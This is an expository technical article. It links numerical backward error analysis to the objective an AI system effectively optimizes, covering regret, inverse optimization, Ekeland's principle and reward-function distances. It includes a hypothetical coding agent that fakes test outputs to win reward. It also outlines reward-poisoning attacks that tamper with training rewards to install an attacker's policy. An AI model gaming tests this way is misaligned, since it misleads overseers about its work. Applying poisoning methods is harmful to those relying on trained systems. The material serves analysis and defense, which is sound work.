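# Backward Error Analysis and the Objective an AI System Effectively Optimizes

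## Backward error, forward error and what they mean for objectives

Numerical analysts developed backward error analysis in the middle of the twentieth century as a way to judge inexact answers. A computer works with a limited number of digits and rounds at almost every step, so its answer is rarely the true one. The distance between the two is the forward error. To find the backward error, the analyst looks for a problem that the computed answer solves exactly and measures how far that problem is from the original one.

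The designers of an AI system write down an objective to capture what they want, but the trained system's behavior usually matches neither the objective nor their intent exactly. One can measure how far the behavior falls short, or find the objective for which that behavior would have been the best possible and measure how far that objective is from the intended one. One of these distances can be small when the other is large. Numerical analysts worked out why decades ago, on problems much simpler than AI.

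### For which problem is this answer exact?

James Wilkinson, a mathematician at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, made backward error analysis famous. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *James (Jim) Hardy Wilkinson*, he asked "whether there is a tiny perturbation of the data" for which exact arithmetic would have given the output the machine produced.

Hammarling and Higham trace how Wilkinson arrived at this idea. During the Second World War he solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, carrying ten decimal digits. He saw leading zeros appear late in the calculation and became convinced that at most six figures of the answer could be right. When he substituted the answer into the equations, the two sides agreed to all ten figures.

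The general idea came later, on an early computer called the Pilot ACE. Wilkinson was computing eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Ax = \lambda x$ for some nonzero vector $x$, with a technique that most people thought extremely unstable. As Hammarling (2019), in *James Hardy Wilkinson*, recounts, the laboratory routinely computed the leftover $r = Ax - \lambda x$ as a check. It kept coming out tiny. Wilkinson noticed that if $x$ has length 1, then

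$$(A - r x^T)\,x = \lambda x$$

holds exactly. His flawed answer for $A$ was a flawless answer for a matrix that differed from $A$ by no more than the size of $r$. He did not claim to be first: he credited John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine's 1947 paper with the first such analysis, and praised an unpublished 1954 report by Wallace Givens.

A problem can be written as a function $f$ that turns data $x$ into an answer $f(x)$. If $y$ is the answer actually obtained, the backward error in the modern definition, which Higham gives in *What Is Backward Error?*, is the size of the smallest change $\Delta x$ for which $y = f(x + \Delta x)$, usually relative to the size of $x$. The definition uses the smallest change because many different changes may produce the same $y$.

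For a linear system $Ax = b$ one can compute it directly. Substitute the candidate $y$ and take the residual, $r = b - Ay$, which is whatever the candidate fails to account for. If only $A$ may change, the backward error is

$$\frac{\|r\|}{\|A\|\,\|y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it stretches one. If $b$ may change too, the denominator grows to $\|A\|\|y\| + \|b\|$, a formula that Gratton, Jiránek and Vasseur (2013), in *Energy Backward Error*, credit to Rigal and Gaches. Neither version needs the true answer, which is a large part of the appeal. Nobody can compute a forward error directly without already knowing what they are trying to find.

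What connects the two errors is the condition number, which measures how strongly a problem magnifies small changes in its data. For a linear system it is $\kappa(A) = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$. Other problems have their own: by the formula in Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), taking the logarithm of 1.001 magnifies relative changes about a thousandfold. The rule of thumb is

$$\text{forward error} \;\lesssim\; \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error}.$$

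### An example with two equations

Take the system

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad x_1 + 1.0001\,x_2 = 2.0001.$$

The true answer is $(1, 1)$. Suppose a solver returns $(2, 0)$. Both left-hand sides then equal 2, so the first equation holds exactly and the second misses by 0.0001. Each component is off by 1, and the relative forward error is 100 percent, even though the answer looks good when checked by substitution.

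The nearby problem is easy to exhibit. Change the coefficient of $x_1$ in the second equation from 1 to 1.00005, and $(2, 0)$ solves the system exactly. Relative to the size of the matrix that is a change of 0.000025, and the formula above confirms that no smaller change to the matrix will do. The condition number is about 40,000. Multiply the two and the rule gives a forward error of about 1, or 100 percent, which is what happened. (The rule is a first-order approximation. A strict inequality, treating the whole residual as a change to $b$, gives a ceiling of 1.41.)

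The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so tilting one very slightly moves their crossing point a long way. This sensitivity depends on direction. The candidate $(2, 2)$ is as far from the true solution as $(2, 0)$, but it misses both equations by about 2. Making it an exact solution requires changing the matrix by half its own size, for instance by halving every coefficient. The candidates $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ therefore have the same forward error, but their backward errors are 0.000025 and 0.5 respectively.

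Conditioning is a property of the problem, so a better solver cannot improve it. *How good is your answer?*, a short teaching note, separates two questions: whether the answer is exact for a nearby problem, and whether nearby problems have nearby answers. A good answer is guaranteed only if both are true. The note then describes a "magic method" that rounds the problem to finite precision, solves the rounded problem perfectly and rounds the result. On a badly conditioned problem, even this method can give an answer far from the true one, because the first rounding has already changed the problem.

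### When a nearby problem is good enough

Whether a solver is at fault for returning $(2, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$ depends on where the coefficients came from. If someone measured them to an accuracy of only 0.0001, then $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ are both exact answers to systems that the measurements cannot tell apart. The solver has done as well as the data allow, and a more accurate answer would require better data.

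Wilkinson (1968), in *A survey of error analysis of matrix algorithms*, wrote that the advantage of backward error analysis is that it puts errors of computation "on the same footing as errors in the data". Both become changes to the problem, in the same units, so one can compare them. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, give backward error two uses. One can compare it with the uncertainty in the data to decide whether the answer is acceptable, or combine it with a condition number to bound the forward error. An answer can pass the comparison and still be useless, as $(2, 0)$ would be to someone who needed $x_2$.

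In its handbook for the HP-15C calculator, HP asked whether backward error analysis is a good idea at all, and granted it only the merit of sparing users from having to know about the machine's internal errors. That merit matters more for an AI system than for a calculator, because nobody can read the AI system's internals well.

Everything so far allowed any change to the data, but often some changes make no sense. The entries of a matrix may have to follow a pattern, or some of them may be known exactly. The analyst should then use the structured backward error, which counts only changes that respect those facts and can be much larger. Suppose that in the example only the coefficient 1.0001 is open to doubt. The candidate $(2, 0)$ multiplies that coefficient by zero, so no value of it will make the second equation hold, and the structured backward error is infinite. Higham and Higham show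 that this can also happen when the changes must preserve symmetry and leave certain entries alone, and that even a finite structured backward error can exceed the unstructured one by an arbitrarily large factor. But requiring only that a symmetric matrix stay symmetric makes little difference if one measures the change by the matrix norm used above.

Gratton and colleagues make a related point about linear systems that approximate differential equations describing something physical. A change to the right-hand side $b$ can be interpreted as a slightly different force or source, but a change to the matrix may produce a system that no longer corresponds to any equation of the original kind. The computed answer is then exact for a nearby problem that nobody could have meant to pose, so a small backward error is less reassuring than it seems.

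Sometimes no change to the data, however large, makes the computed answer exact. Higham's example is the outer product, the table of all products $u_i v_j$ of the entries of two vectors. In such a table every row is a multiple of every other. If both vectors are $(1.1, 1.3)$ and each product is rounded to two digits, the rows are $(1.2, 1.4)$ and $(1.4, 1.7)$. These are not multiples of each other, so no pair of vectors has this table as its exact outer product, even though each entry is nearly right. The usual remedy is to allow a small change to the answer as well as to the data, and to call the result nearly the right answer to nearly the right problem.

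### Policies, rewards and regret

To say the same things about behavior, we need a definition of "best behavior". Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, has a standard one. The field's basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the system takes an action $a$. The system receives a number, the reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

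Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, and the regret of any other policy is the shortfall,

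$$\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi),$$

the form that *PAGAR* (2023), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, also uses. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the sum has one term.

Regret is a better forward error for behavior than any direct distance between policies, because two policies can differ in every action and be equally good. When two actions tie, a tiny change in reward makes one of them the unique best choice, so the optimal policy can change completely with almost no regret.

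### The translation

The correspondence between the two fields is an analogy, and most of it fits on a few lines.

| Numerical analysis | Behavior of an AI system |
|---|---|
| data of the problem | objective |
| exact answer | optimal policy |
| computed answer | actual behavior |
| forward error | regret |
| backward error | smallest change of objective that makes the behavior optimal |
| condition number | factor by which a change of objective can grow into regret |
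| uncertainty in the data | uncertainty about what the designers want |

For example, suppose a system chooses at every step between a proper action and a shortcut whose reward is 0.02 lower, and it always takes the shortcut. Lowering the reward for the proper action by 0.01 and raising the reward for the shortcut by 0.01 makes the two equal, so the system's behavior is optimal under the changed rewards. The backward error is therefore 0.01, if we measure a change of objective by the largest change to any single reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the regret under the original rewards is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, which is 200 times the backward error.

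One difference missing from the table is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since no policy can then beat another. If any change of reward is admissible, behavior therefore always has a finite backward error, which is at most 1 relative to the size of the original reward. The backward error can be infinite, as in the example with a single doubtful coefficient, only when the admissible changes are restricted. For example, if the designers hold fixed the rewards for two actions at some final choice, and the system picks the worse one, no admissible objective makes its behavior optimal. Deciding which changes to allow is therefore a substantive choice. The objection from differential equations also applies here. A reward function that differs slightly from the intended one in thousands of unrelated states may be numerically close to it and still correspond to nothing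 that a person could want.

In practice, there are at least two objectives before an AI system does anything. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. In one of its examples, developers train a model to predict the next word of a text because that is a serviceable proxy for giving sensible responses. Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind's safety researchers made nearly the same distinctions and called the levels the ideal, design and revealed specifications.

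Backward error measures distances between objectives, so we need an objective at all three levels. The intended objective is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified objective is the reward, loss or instruction that the system actually gets. The effective objective is one for which the system's actual behavior is optimal. There are usually many effective objectives, if only because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the backward error is the distance to the nearest one. An effective objective need not exist anywhere inside the system. Wilkinson's analysis was valid even though the Pilot ACE never stored his matrix $A - r x^T$.

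We can use these terms to locate a fault. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gives the example of a student who copies homework to get a good mark. A coding agent might be able to either repair a program or fake the outputs that the tests check. The designers value a repair at 1 and a fake at 0. The specified reward counts tests passed, minus a small penalty for computing time, and comes to 0.99 for the repair and 1 for the fake, so the agent fakes the outputs.

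Relative to the specified objective, the agent's regret and backward error are both zero. The solver returned the exact answer to the problem posed, so the fault lies in the problem's data. Relative to the intended objective, the regret is 1 and the backward error is 0.5, because faking becomes an optimal choice only if the objective is changed to value repairs and fakes equally. "How well did training optimize the reward?" is therefore the wrong question to ask about specification gaming, since an agent can optimize the reward perfectly and still behave as badly as possible.

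*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves a version of this for rewards that a system learns from comparisons. In the 2025 paper's central example, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. It therefore rewards states that are only useful for reaching a goal as though they were goals themselves. A policy that is exactly optimal for the learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, while the best policy earns 0.75 under one admissible choice of the example's two parameters ($M = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$).

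Real systems usually combine imperfect training with an inaccurate specification. If the behavior has backward error $\eta$ relative to the specified objective, and the specified objective lies at distance $\delta$ from the intended one, then the backward error relative to the intended objective is at most $\eta + \delta$, because one can change the intended objective into the specified one and then into one that the behavior optimizes. This again puts the two errors on Wilkinson's "same footing". The analogy with numerical analysis is incomplete, however, because engineers can often say how accurate a measurement is, while designers can seldom put a number on $\delta$. Designers therefore have no ready threshold below which a backward error counts as success.

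Alignment research seldom, if ever, uses the term "backward error" in this sense, though it often studies the same relation. A lemma in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) comes close. It concerns a reward model, which is a learned stand-in for the true reward, and measures the model's error as a root mean square over responses from a reference policy. Given a reward model $\hat r$, two policies $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, and an error size $\varepsilon$, there is always a true reward within $\varepsilon$ of the model under which $\hat\pi$ trails $\pi^*$ by at least its shortfall according to the model plus

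$$\varepsilon \cdot \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{(\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

The square root acts as a condition number. It is large when the two policies differ in how often they give responses that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives. If $\hat\pi$ always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 tries, and $\pi^*$ always gives a common one, the factor is about 100, and an average error of 0.01 in the reward model can lead to a loss of 1.

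That result depends on how one measures the error, as conditioning always does. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares squared error with pairwise error, which concerns how a reward model ranks pairs of responses, and proves that a small value of either does not guarantee a small value of the other. In one construction, most responses have nearly equal true rewards, so noise about as small as the gaps between them scrambles their order but leaves the squared error tiny. The paper also proves that no bound on regret holds across all problems if it uses only the pairwise error and a particular measure of how much the policy differs from the reference policy. Only some measures of a reward model's error are informative about regret.

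## Theorems on when an imperfect answer is the exact optimum of a changed objective

Whether backward error provides information beyond regret depends on which changes to the objective we allow. If we allow every change, it provides almost none, and the proof takes two lines.

### A free choice among options

Suppose a system picks one option from a list. The objective gives each option $i$ a utility $u_i$, and the chosen option $c$ falls short of the best option $b$ by $g = u_b - u_c$. If we measure a change of objective by the largest change to any single utility, the smallest change that makes $c$ optimal has size $g/2$.

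Changes of at most $\delta$ leave $c$ with at most $u_c + \delta$ and $b$ with at least $u_b - \delta$, so $c$ cannot match $b$ unless $2\delta \ge g$. Raising $c$ by $g/2$ and lowering every option still above it to the same level makes $c$ optimal, and no option changes by more than $g/2$.

In a free choice, the condition number is 2 for every problem, so the backward error is always half the regret $g$. The coding agent that faked its test outputs, for example, had a regret of 1 and a backward error of 0.5. Measuring the change differently adds little information. The sum of the sizes of all the changes is $g$, and the square root of the sum of their squares is between $0.71g$ and $g$.

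The result changes for systems that choose at random, as language models usually do. A random choice is optimal only if every option it might produce ties for best, so $g$ must be the shortfall of the worst option with nonzero probability. If a model gives a response worth 1 on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and a response worth 0 on the other, its regret is 0.001 and its backward error is 0.5. The two numbers now differ only because backward error does not depend on how rare the bad response is.

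Backward error and regret differ in a more useful way when the options share parts. In the earlier example of a system that always takes a shortcut, the regret was 2. The backward error is 1 if we can change the value of each whole policy independently, but 0.01 if we can change only the reward for each action, because every such change counts again at each later step. Changing only the rewards for single actions restricts how we can change the values of policies, and that restriction separates backward error from regret.

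### Smooth objectives and the gradient

The same thing happens in continuous optimization, where the answer is a list of numbers and the objective is usually a cost, so that smaller is better. Gratton, Mouffe and Toint (2009), in *Stopping rules and backward error analysis for bound-constrained optimization*, considered the problem of minimizing a smooth function $f(x)$ when each variable must stay between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. They did not allow arbitrary changes to $f$. Their changed problem is

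$$\min_x\; f(x) + \Delta g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad l + \Delta l \le x \le u + \Delta u.$$

The linear term tilts the graph of $f$ without bending it, and the other two changes shift the bounds. The backward error of a candidate $\tilde x$ is the smallest combined size of tilt and shifts that makes $\tilde x$ a first-order critical point, where the slope in each variable is zero unless it pushes that variable against a bound.

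If the bounds don't restrict $\tilde x$, the tilted function must have zero slope there for $\tilde x$ to be its optimum. Its slope at $\tilde x$ is $\nabla f(\tilde x) + \Delta g$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes in each direction, so the only tilt that works is $\Delta g = -\nabla f(\tilde x)$. The backward error is therefore the length of the gradient at $\tilde x$, which most optimization programs already compute.

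A bound offers a second kind of repair, since one can move the bound to the candidate and leave the slope alone. If a variable must be at least 0, the candidate has it at 0.1 and the slope there is 3, then flattening the slope takes a change of 3 and moving the bound takes only 0.1. The cheaper repair counts for each variable. With equal weights on slopes and bounds, the backward error is the length of

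$$P\big(\tilde x - \nabla f(\tilde x)\big) - \tilde x,$$

where $P$ moves a point to the nearest one within the bounds. Programmers already used this quantity to decide when to stop an optimizer, without deriving it as a backward error.

The function $f(x) = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + 0.01\,x_2^2)$, a stretched bowl with no bounds on $x$, has its minimum at $(0,0)$ and gradient $(x_1,\, 0.01\,x_2)$. At $(0,1)$ the gradient has length 0.01, and subtracting $0.01\,x_2$ from $f$ makes $(0,1)$ the exact minimum.

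| Point | Backward error | Distance from the minimum | Excess value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(0.1, 0)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The regret, or excess value, is the same at $(0,1)$ and $(0.1,0)$, but the backward error is ten times larger at $(0.1,0)$. If changes of any shape were allowed, we could raise the objective near its minimum and lower it near either point, and by the $g/2$ result both points would have a backward error of 0.0025.

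The curvature of the bowl determines the conditioning here. If the curvature is at least $m$ in every direction, the distance from the minimum is at most $\|\nabla f\|/m$ and the excess value at most $\|\nabla f\|^2/2m$. Both limits hold with equality at $(0,1)$, with $m = 0.01$. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence of a good answer where the function is nearly flat.

Gratton, Mouffe and Toint tested a stopping rule for problems with inexact data. Their test problem was to find the surface of least area stretched over an obstacle, with 3,969 variables and a deliberate error of about 0.01 in the gradient. A conventional rule with an extremely strict tolerance stopped after 493 iterations. Their rule, which stopped once the backward error was well below the known error, took 228, and the two final values differed by less than three parts in a billion. The number of evaluations of $f$,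 which often take up most of the computing time, fell only from 147 to 137.

One limitation of this definition is that a hilltop also has a backward error of zero, because its slope is zero, even though it is the worst point in its neighborhood. No tilt can turn it into a minimum because tilting leaves curvature unchanged.

Some sensible stopping tests are not backward errors. A common one estimates how far the cost could fall within a distance of 1 from the candidate. Suppose the cost falls at a constant rate $t$ toward a bound that is a distance $t$ away. The possible fall is $t^2$, but making the candidate optimal requires tilting the cost by $t$ or shifting the bound by $t$. Because $t^2$ shrinks faster than $t$ as $t$ approaches zero, no fixed way of measuring the repair can match the test. Gratton, Mouffe and Toint proved this in general. In this example the test computes the regret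 exactly, so it is a forward error.

### Ekeland's variational principle

If we judge an answer by how much the objective must change to make it exactly optimal, a very good answer can look bad. Let $f(x) = 100\,|x|$, and let the candidate be $x = 0.00001$. Its value exceeds the minimum by only 0.001, yet no tilt smaller than 100 makes it optimal. It would be more reasonable to say that the candidate is very close to the exact minimizer, $x = 0$.

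Ekeland (1974), in *On the Variational Principle*, proved a theorem of this kind that needs no gradients. Let $V$ be a complete metric space, which is a set with a notion of distance and no missing limit points. Let $F$ assign to each point of $V$ a real number or $+\infty$. Suppose that $F$ is finite somewhere, is bounded below, and is lower semicontinuous, which means roughly that at any jump it takes the lower value. Let $\varepsilon > 0$, and let $u$ be a point whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the greatest lower bound: $F(u) \le \inf F + \varepsilon$. Then for every $\lambda > 0$ there is a point $v$ with

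$$F(v) \le F(u), \qquad d(u,v) \le \lambda, \qquad F(w) > F(v) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\,d(v,w) \;\text{ for all } w \ne v.$$

The third condition means that $v$ is the unique minimizer of the changed objective $F(w) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\,d(v,w)$. The added term is a cone with its tip at $v$, and its slope $\varepsilon/\lambda$ measures how much the objective has changed.

The proof starts at $u$ and moves to another point only if $F$ falls by at least $\varepsilon/\lambda$ per unit of distance. Since $F$ can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the moves stay within $\lambda$ of $u$. Ekeland chooses each move to achieve at least half of the fall still available. The moves then converge to a limit, which exists because the space is complete. No further move from that limit qualifies, which is the third condition.

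The principle makes $v$ optimal, and $v$ may differ from $u$, so the answer can change as well as the objective. Numerical analysts allow the same for the outer product when they accept nearly the right answer to nearly the right problem. Halving $\lambda$, the distance that the answer may move, doubles the slope of the cone. For the point $(0,1)$ in the stretched bowl, $\varepsilon$ is 0.005. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the slope is 0.01, and $v$ can be $(0,1)$ itself. With $\lambda = 1$ the slope is 0.005, and the answer has to move, for instance to $(0, 0.5)$.

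Ekeland studied problems that may have no best answer, such as Plateau's problem of finding the surface of least area with a given edge. In a standard formulation, this problem can lack a solution, but Ekeland proved that arbitrarily small linear changes to the objective give it a unique one.

Craven (2001) proved in *Perturbations and Approximate Minimum in Constrained Optimization* that, under regularity conditions, an approximate minimum is itself a local minimum of a changed problem. The result requires good conditioning, meaning that a small change to the problem moves its minimum only slightly.

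Ekeland's principle also justifies stopping rules for functions with kinks. Many algorithms replace the function near the current point $x$ with a simpler model, jump to the model's minimum $x^+$, and repeat. The slope is a poor guide to when to stop. For example, on $|\tfrac12 x^2 + x|$, one such algorithm approaches a minimum at 0 while the slope at its successive points stays close to 1. Drusvyatskiy, Ioffe and Lewis (2019), in *Nonsmooth optimization using Taylor-like models*, proved that one can stop when the steps become short. A corollary in the paper shows that if the model's error is at most $\tfrac{\eta}{2}$ times the squared distance from $x$, then after a step of length $s$ there is a point within $s$ of $x^+$ at which the slope is at most $5\eta s$. The algorithm doesn't have to find this point. With $\eta = 1$ and a step of 0.001, the slope there is at most 0.005.

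### Inverse optimization

Operations researchers start from a decision and look for the objective that would make it optimal. They call this inverse optimization. The survey *Inverse Optimization* by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) describes the classical version for linear programs, problems in which one chooses quantities $x$ to minimize a total cost $c^T x$ subject to linear constraints $Ax \ge b$. Given an original cost vector $\hat c$ and an observed decision $\hat x$, solve

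$$\min_{c,\,\lambda}\; \|c - \hat c\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c = A^T\lambda,\quad \lambda \ge 0,\quad \lambda^T(A\hat x - b) = 0.$$

The minimum is a backward error in which only the cost vector may change. The vector $\lambda$ assigns a weight to each constraint, and the last condition allows nonzero weights only on constraints that $\hat x$ satisfies with equality. When such weights exist, any move that lowers the cost also breaks a constraint, so $\hat x$ is optimal. If we measure the change by its largest component or by the sum of its components, both in absolute value, finding the minimum is itself a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu credit this result to Ahuja and Orlin in 2001.

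Suppose a buyer must order at least 10 tonnes in total from two suppliers, and each can deliver at most 8. The first charges 5 per tonne and the second charges 4. The cheapest order takes 2 tonnes from the first supplier and 8 from the second.

| Order | Cost | Regret | Prices that make it optimal | Backward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 8)$ | 42 | 0 | first price at least as high as the second, and not negative | 0 |
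| $(8, 2)$ | 48 | 6 | second price at least as high as the first, and not negative | 0.5 |
| $(5, 5)$ | 45 | 3 | equal and not negative | 0.5 |
| $(5.01, 5.01)$ | 45.09 | 3.09 | both zero | 5 |

The nearest prices that make $(8,2)$ and $(5,5)$ optimal are 4.5 and 4.5, so the two orders have the same backward error even though one wastes twice as much money as the other. The order in the last row buys 0.02 tonnes more than the buyer needs, so at any nonzero prices some small adjustment would lower the bill. It is optimal only when both prices are zero, so the backward error jumps from 0.5 to 5 when the order changes by a hundredth of a tonne.

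Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in a paper also titled *Inverse Optimization*, regarded this as a serious defect, because real decisions are noisy and seldom lie exactly on a boundary. Their remedy also moves the answer. They look for a cost vector and the smallest adjustment $\epsilon^*$ to the decision that together give an exact optimum, and they exclude the zero vector by requiring the sizes of the costs to add up to 1. The nearest boundary of the feasible region then determines the solution. To judge the fit they propose

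$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\|\epsilon^*\|}{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \|\epsilon^i\|},$$

where $\epsilon^i$ is the adjustment needed if the cost vector comes from constraint $i$, and $m$ is the number of constraints. Like the $R^2$ of a regression, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means a perfect fit. For the order $(5.01, 5.01)$, using the version that measures the adjustments by their effect on cost, the three adjustments are 0.01, 2.99 and 2.99, which gives $\rho \approx 0.995$. An order that looked as bad as possible now looks nearly perfect.

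However, $\rho$ does not depend on the original prices, so the order $(8,2)$, mostly from the more expensive supplier, scores a perfect 1. A high $\rho$ is evidence that the decision is nearly optimal for some nonzero cost vector, which may be far from the intended one. $\rho$ also depends on constraints that have nothing to do with the decision. If each supplier could deliver a little more, the average in the denominator would rise and so would $\rho$.

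### When no allowed change works

Suppose the only uncertainty is a tax that adds the same amount to both suppliers' prices. The first supplier then always costs 1 more than the second, so no tax makes $(8,2)$ optimal, and the structured backward error is infinite.

*On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2026) studies how hard it is to tell whether a given decision is optimal for some allowed setting of a linear program's adjustable parameters. These parameters are themselves subject to linear limits, and they determine the cost vector, the constraint limits or both. If they affect only the costs, the question can be settled quickly by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. If they affect the limits of inequality constraints, the question is NP-complete even when the costs are fixed, which means that no known method solves it quickly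 in every case.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the constraints. For each true-or-false variable, it introduces a parameter $x$ between 0 and 1 and a quantity $y$ that cannot exceed $x$ or $1-x$. The objective rewards a large $y$, but the target decision has $y = 0$, which is optimal only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. Finding limits that make the target decision optimal then amounts to solving the puzzle. The difficulty disappears if the target also specifies how much slack each constraint has. It can be much easier to test whether a system's odd decision fits a slightly different objective than whether it fits the intended objective under unknown limits on what the system could do.

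Buchheim and Duer also distinguish making a decision an optimum from making it the only optimum. At prices of 4.5 and 4.5, the order $(8,2)$ ties with every other way of buying exactly 10 tonnes. At prices of 4.49 and 4.51, a change of 0.51, it is the unique optimum. The order $(5,5)$ cannot be the unique optimum at any prices, because it lies midway between two other orders and cannot be cheaper than both.

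### Is every behavior optimal for something?

The free-goods prices in the buyer's problem point to a general objection. Every behavior is optimal for an objective that values everything equally. Ruling out that objective doesn't help, because another assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to anything else. The claim that a system behaves as if it optimized something therefore gives no information about the system.

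This is true if we claim only that an effective objective exists. The reply is to restrict the changes and measure their size. The economists Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) did this in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, which measures how far people's investments are from expected utility theory with risk aversion. In that theory, people maximize the probability-weighted value of their money, and an extra dollar is worth less the more they have. Echenique, Imai and Saito grant that a large enough change to people's utilities makes any set of choices fit the theory, and they measure the size of the smallest change that does. One can equally read it as a change in the prices or in people's beliefs about the probabilities.

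For example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two assets pays out. The one that pays on heads costs 1.20 per dollar of payout, the one that pays on tails costs 1.00, and someone buys more of the heads asset. A risk-averse person who knows the coin is fair would never do this, because swapping the two amounts gives the same chance of each payout for less money. The smallest change of belief that makes the purchase optimal raises the probability of heads from 50 to about 54.5 percent, where the odds of heads equal the ratio of the prices.

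The most widely used older measure, the economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index, gives this purchase a perfect score. The index measures how much one must shrink people's budgets before their choices stop contradicting each other, and a single purchase cannot contradict itself. It allows almost any utility function, including one that simply favors money on heads. In data from three experiments with more than 1,000 participants each, Echenique and colleagues found that people with nearly perfect scores on Afriat's index varied widely in how close they came to maximizing expected utility.

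The reply must both measure the size of the change and restrict its form. Measuring size alone gives $g/2$, which is informative but repeats the regret. A restriction to linear prices, with no measure of size, still allows trivial objectives because all the prices can be zero. Using both rules out many explanations, especially when the same change must account for several decisions. Suppose the buyer orders $(8,2)$ when the prices are 5 and 4, and $(2,8)$ when they are 4 and 5. Each order alone has a backward error of 0.5. But suppose the explanation must be a fixed preference between the suppliers, worth the same amount per tonne on both days. The first order then requires a preference for the first supplier worth at least 1, and the second requires a preference for the second supplier worth at least 1. No preference satisfies both, so the structured backward error of the pair is infinite.

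### What the reply leaves to choice

That verdict depends on the class of changes. If an observer also allows a liking for high prices and a fixed cost per tonne that discourages buying too much, both orders can be optimal again. Chan, Lee and Terekhov proved that $\rho$ never falls when more components of the cost vector are free to vary, just as $R^2$ never falls when a regression gains variables. A good fit within a broad class is therefore weaker evidence than the same fit within a narrow one. The mathematics doesn't determine how narrow the class should be. Researchers who compute the nearest reward function for a policy or infer the objective of a language model must make the same choice.

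The measure of size is another choice, and it matters most when different kinds of change compete. In an example by Gratton, Mouffe and Toint, the three reasonable repairs are to change the slopes by up to 4, shift the bounds by up to 4, or change both by up to 3. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two sizes never selects the compromise of changing both, whatever the weights. They recommend weighting each kind of change by the inverse of its known uncertainty, but designers seldom know that uncertainty for an objective.

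One must also decide whether to change the objective, the answer or the data. Two of the economists' indices described in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) change the data. One measures the distance to the nearest consistent set of purchases, and the other counts how many purchases one must discard to make the rest consistent. The paper also describes a tension between two properties that any index should have. The index should be zero exactly when the choices are consistent with maximizing a well-behaved utility function, and it should not change drastically when the data barely change. The buyer's backward error lacks the second property because it jumps from 0.5 to 5.

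Finally, someone must decide how large a change is too large. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models*, argued that classical statistical tests define "significance" too narrowly, and that for most purposes in economics a departure from optimal behavior matters when it is economically rather than statistically significant. By that standard, the buyer who orders $(8,2)$ should worry about wasting 6 on a bill of 48, and a backward error of 0.5 matters only because it led to that loss.

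## Calculations of the nearest reward function for a given policy

Research on computer security already contains methods for finding the nearest reward function under which a policy is optimal. In a reward-poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with a system's rewards during training so that it learns a target policy, which the attacker chose. Large changes attract attention, so the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy optimal. If we substitute the system's actual behavior for the target policy and the intended rewards for the untampered ones, that smallest change is the backward error. The security papers don't draw this parallel, but their algorithms can compute the backward error with almost no adjustment.

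### The attacker's program

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimization problem:

$$\min_R\ \|R-\bar R\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_R(\pi^\dagger)\ \ge\ \rho_R(\pi^\dagger_{s,a})+\epsilon \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s).$$

Here $\bar R$ is the true reward and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The policy $\pi^\dagger_{s,a}$ matches the target except in state $s$, where it takes action $a$. The score $\rho_R(\pi)$ is what a policy earns per step. With discounting, it is the value $J_R(\pi)$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. The exponent $p$ determines how to measure the change in reward, with $p=2$ giving the square root of the sum of the squared changes and $p=\infty$ giving the largest change to any single reward.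 *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) uses the same program for discounted rewards, mostly with $p=2$.

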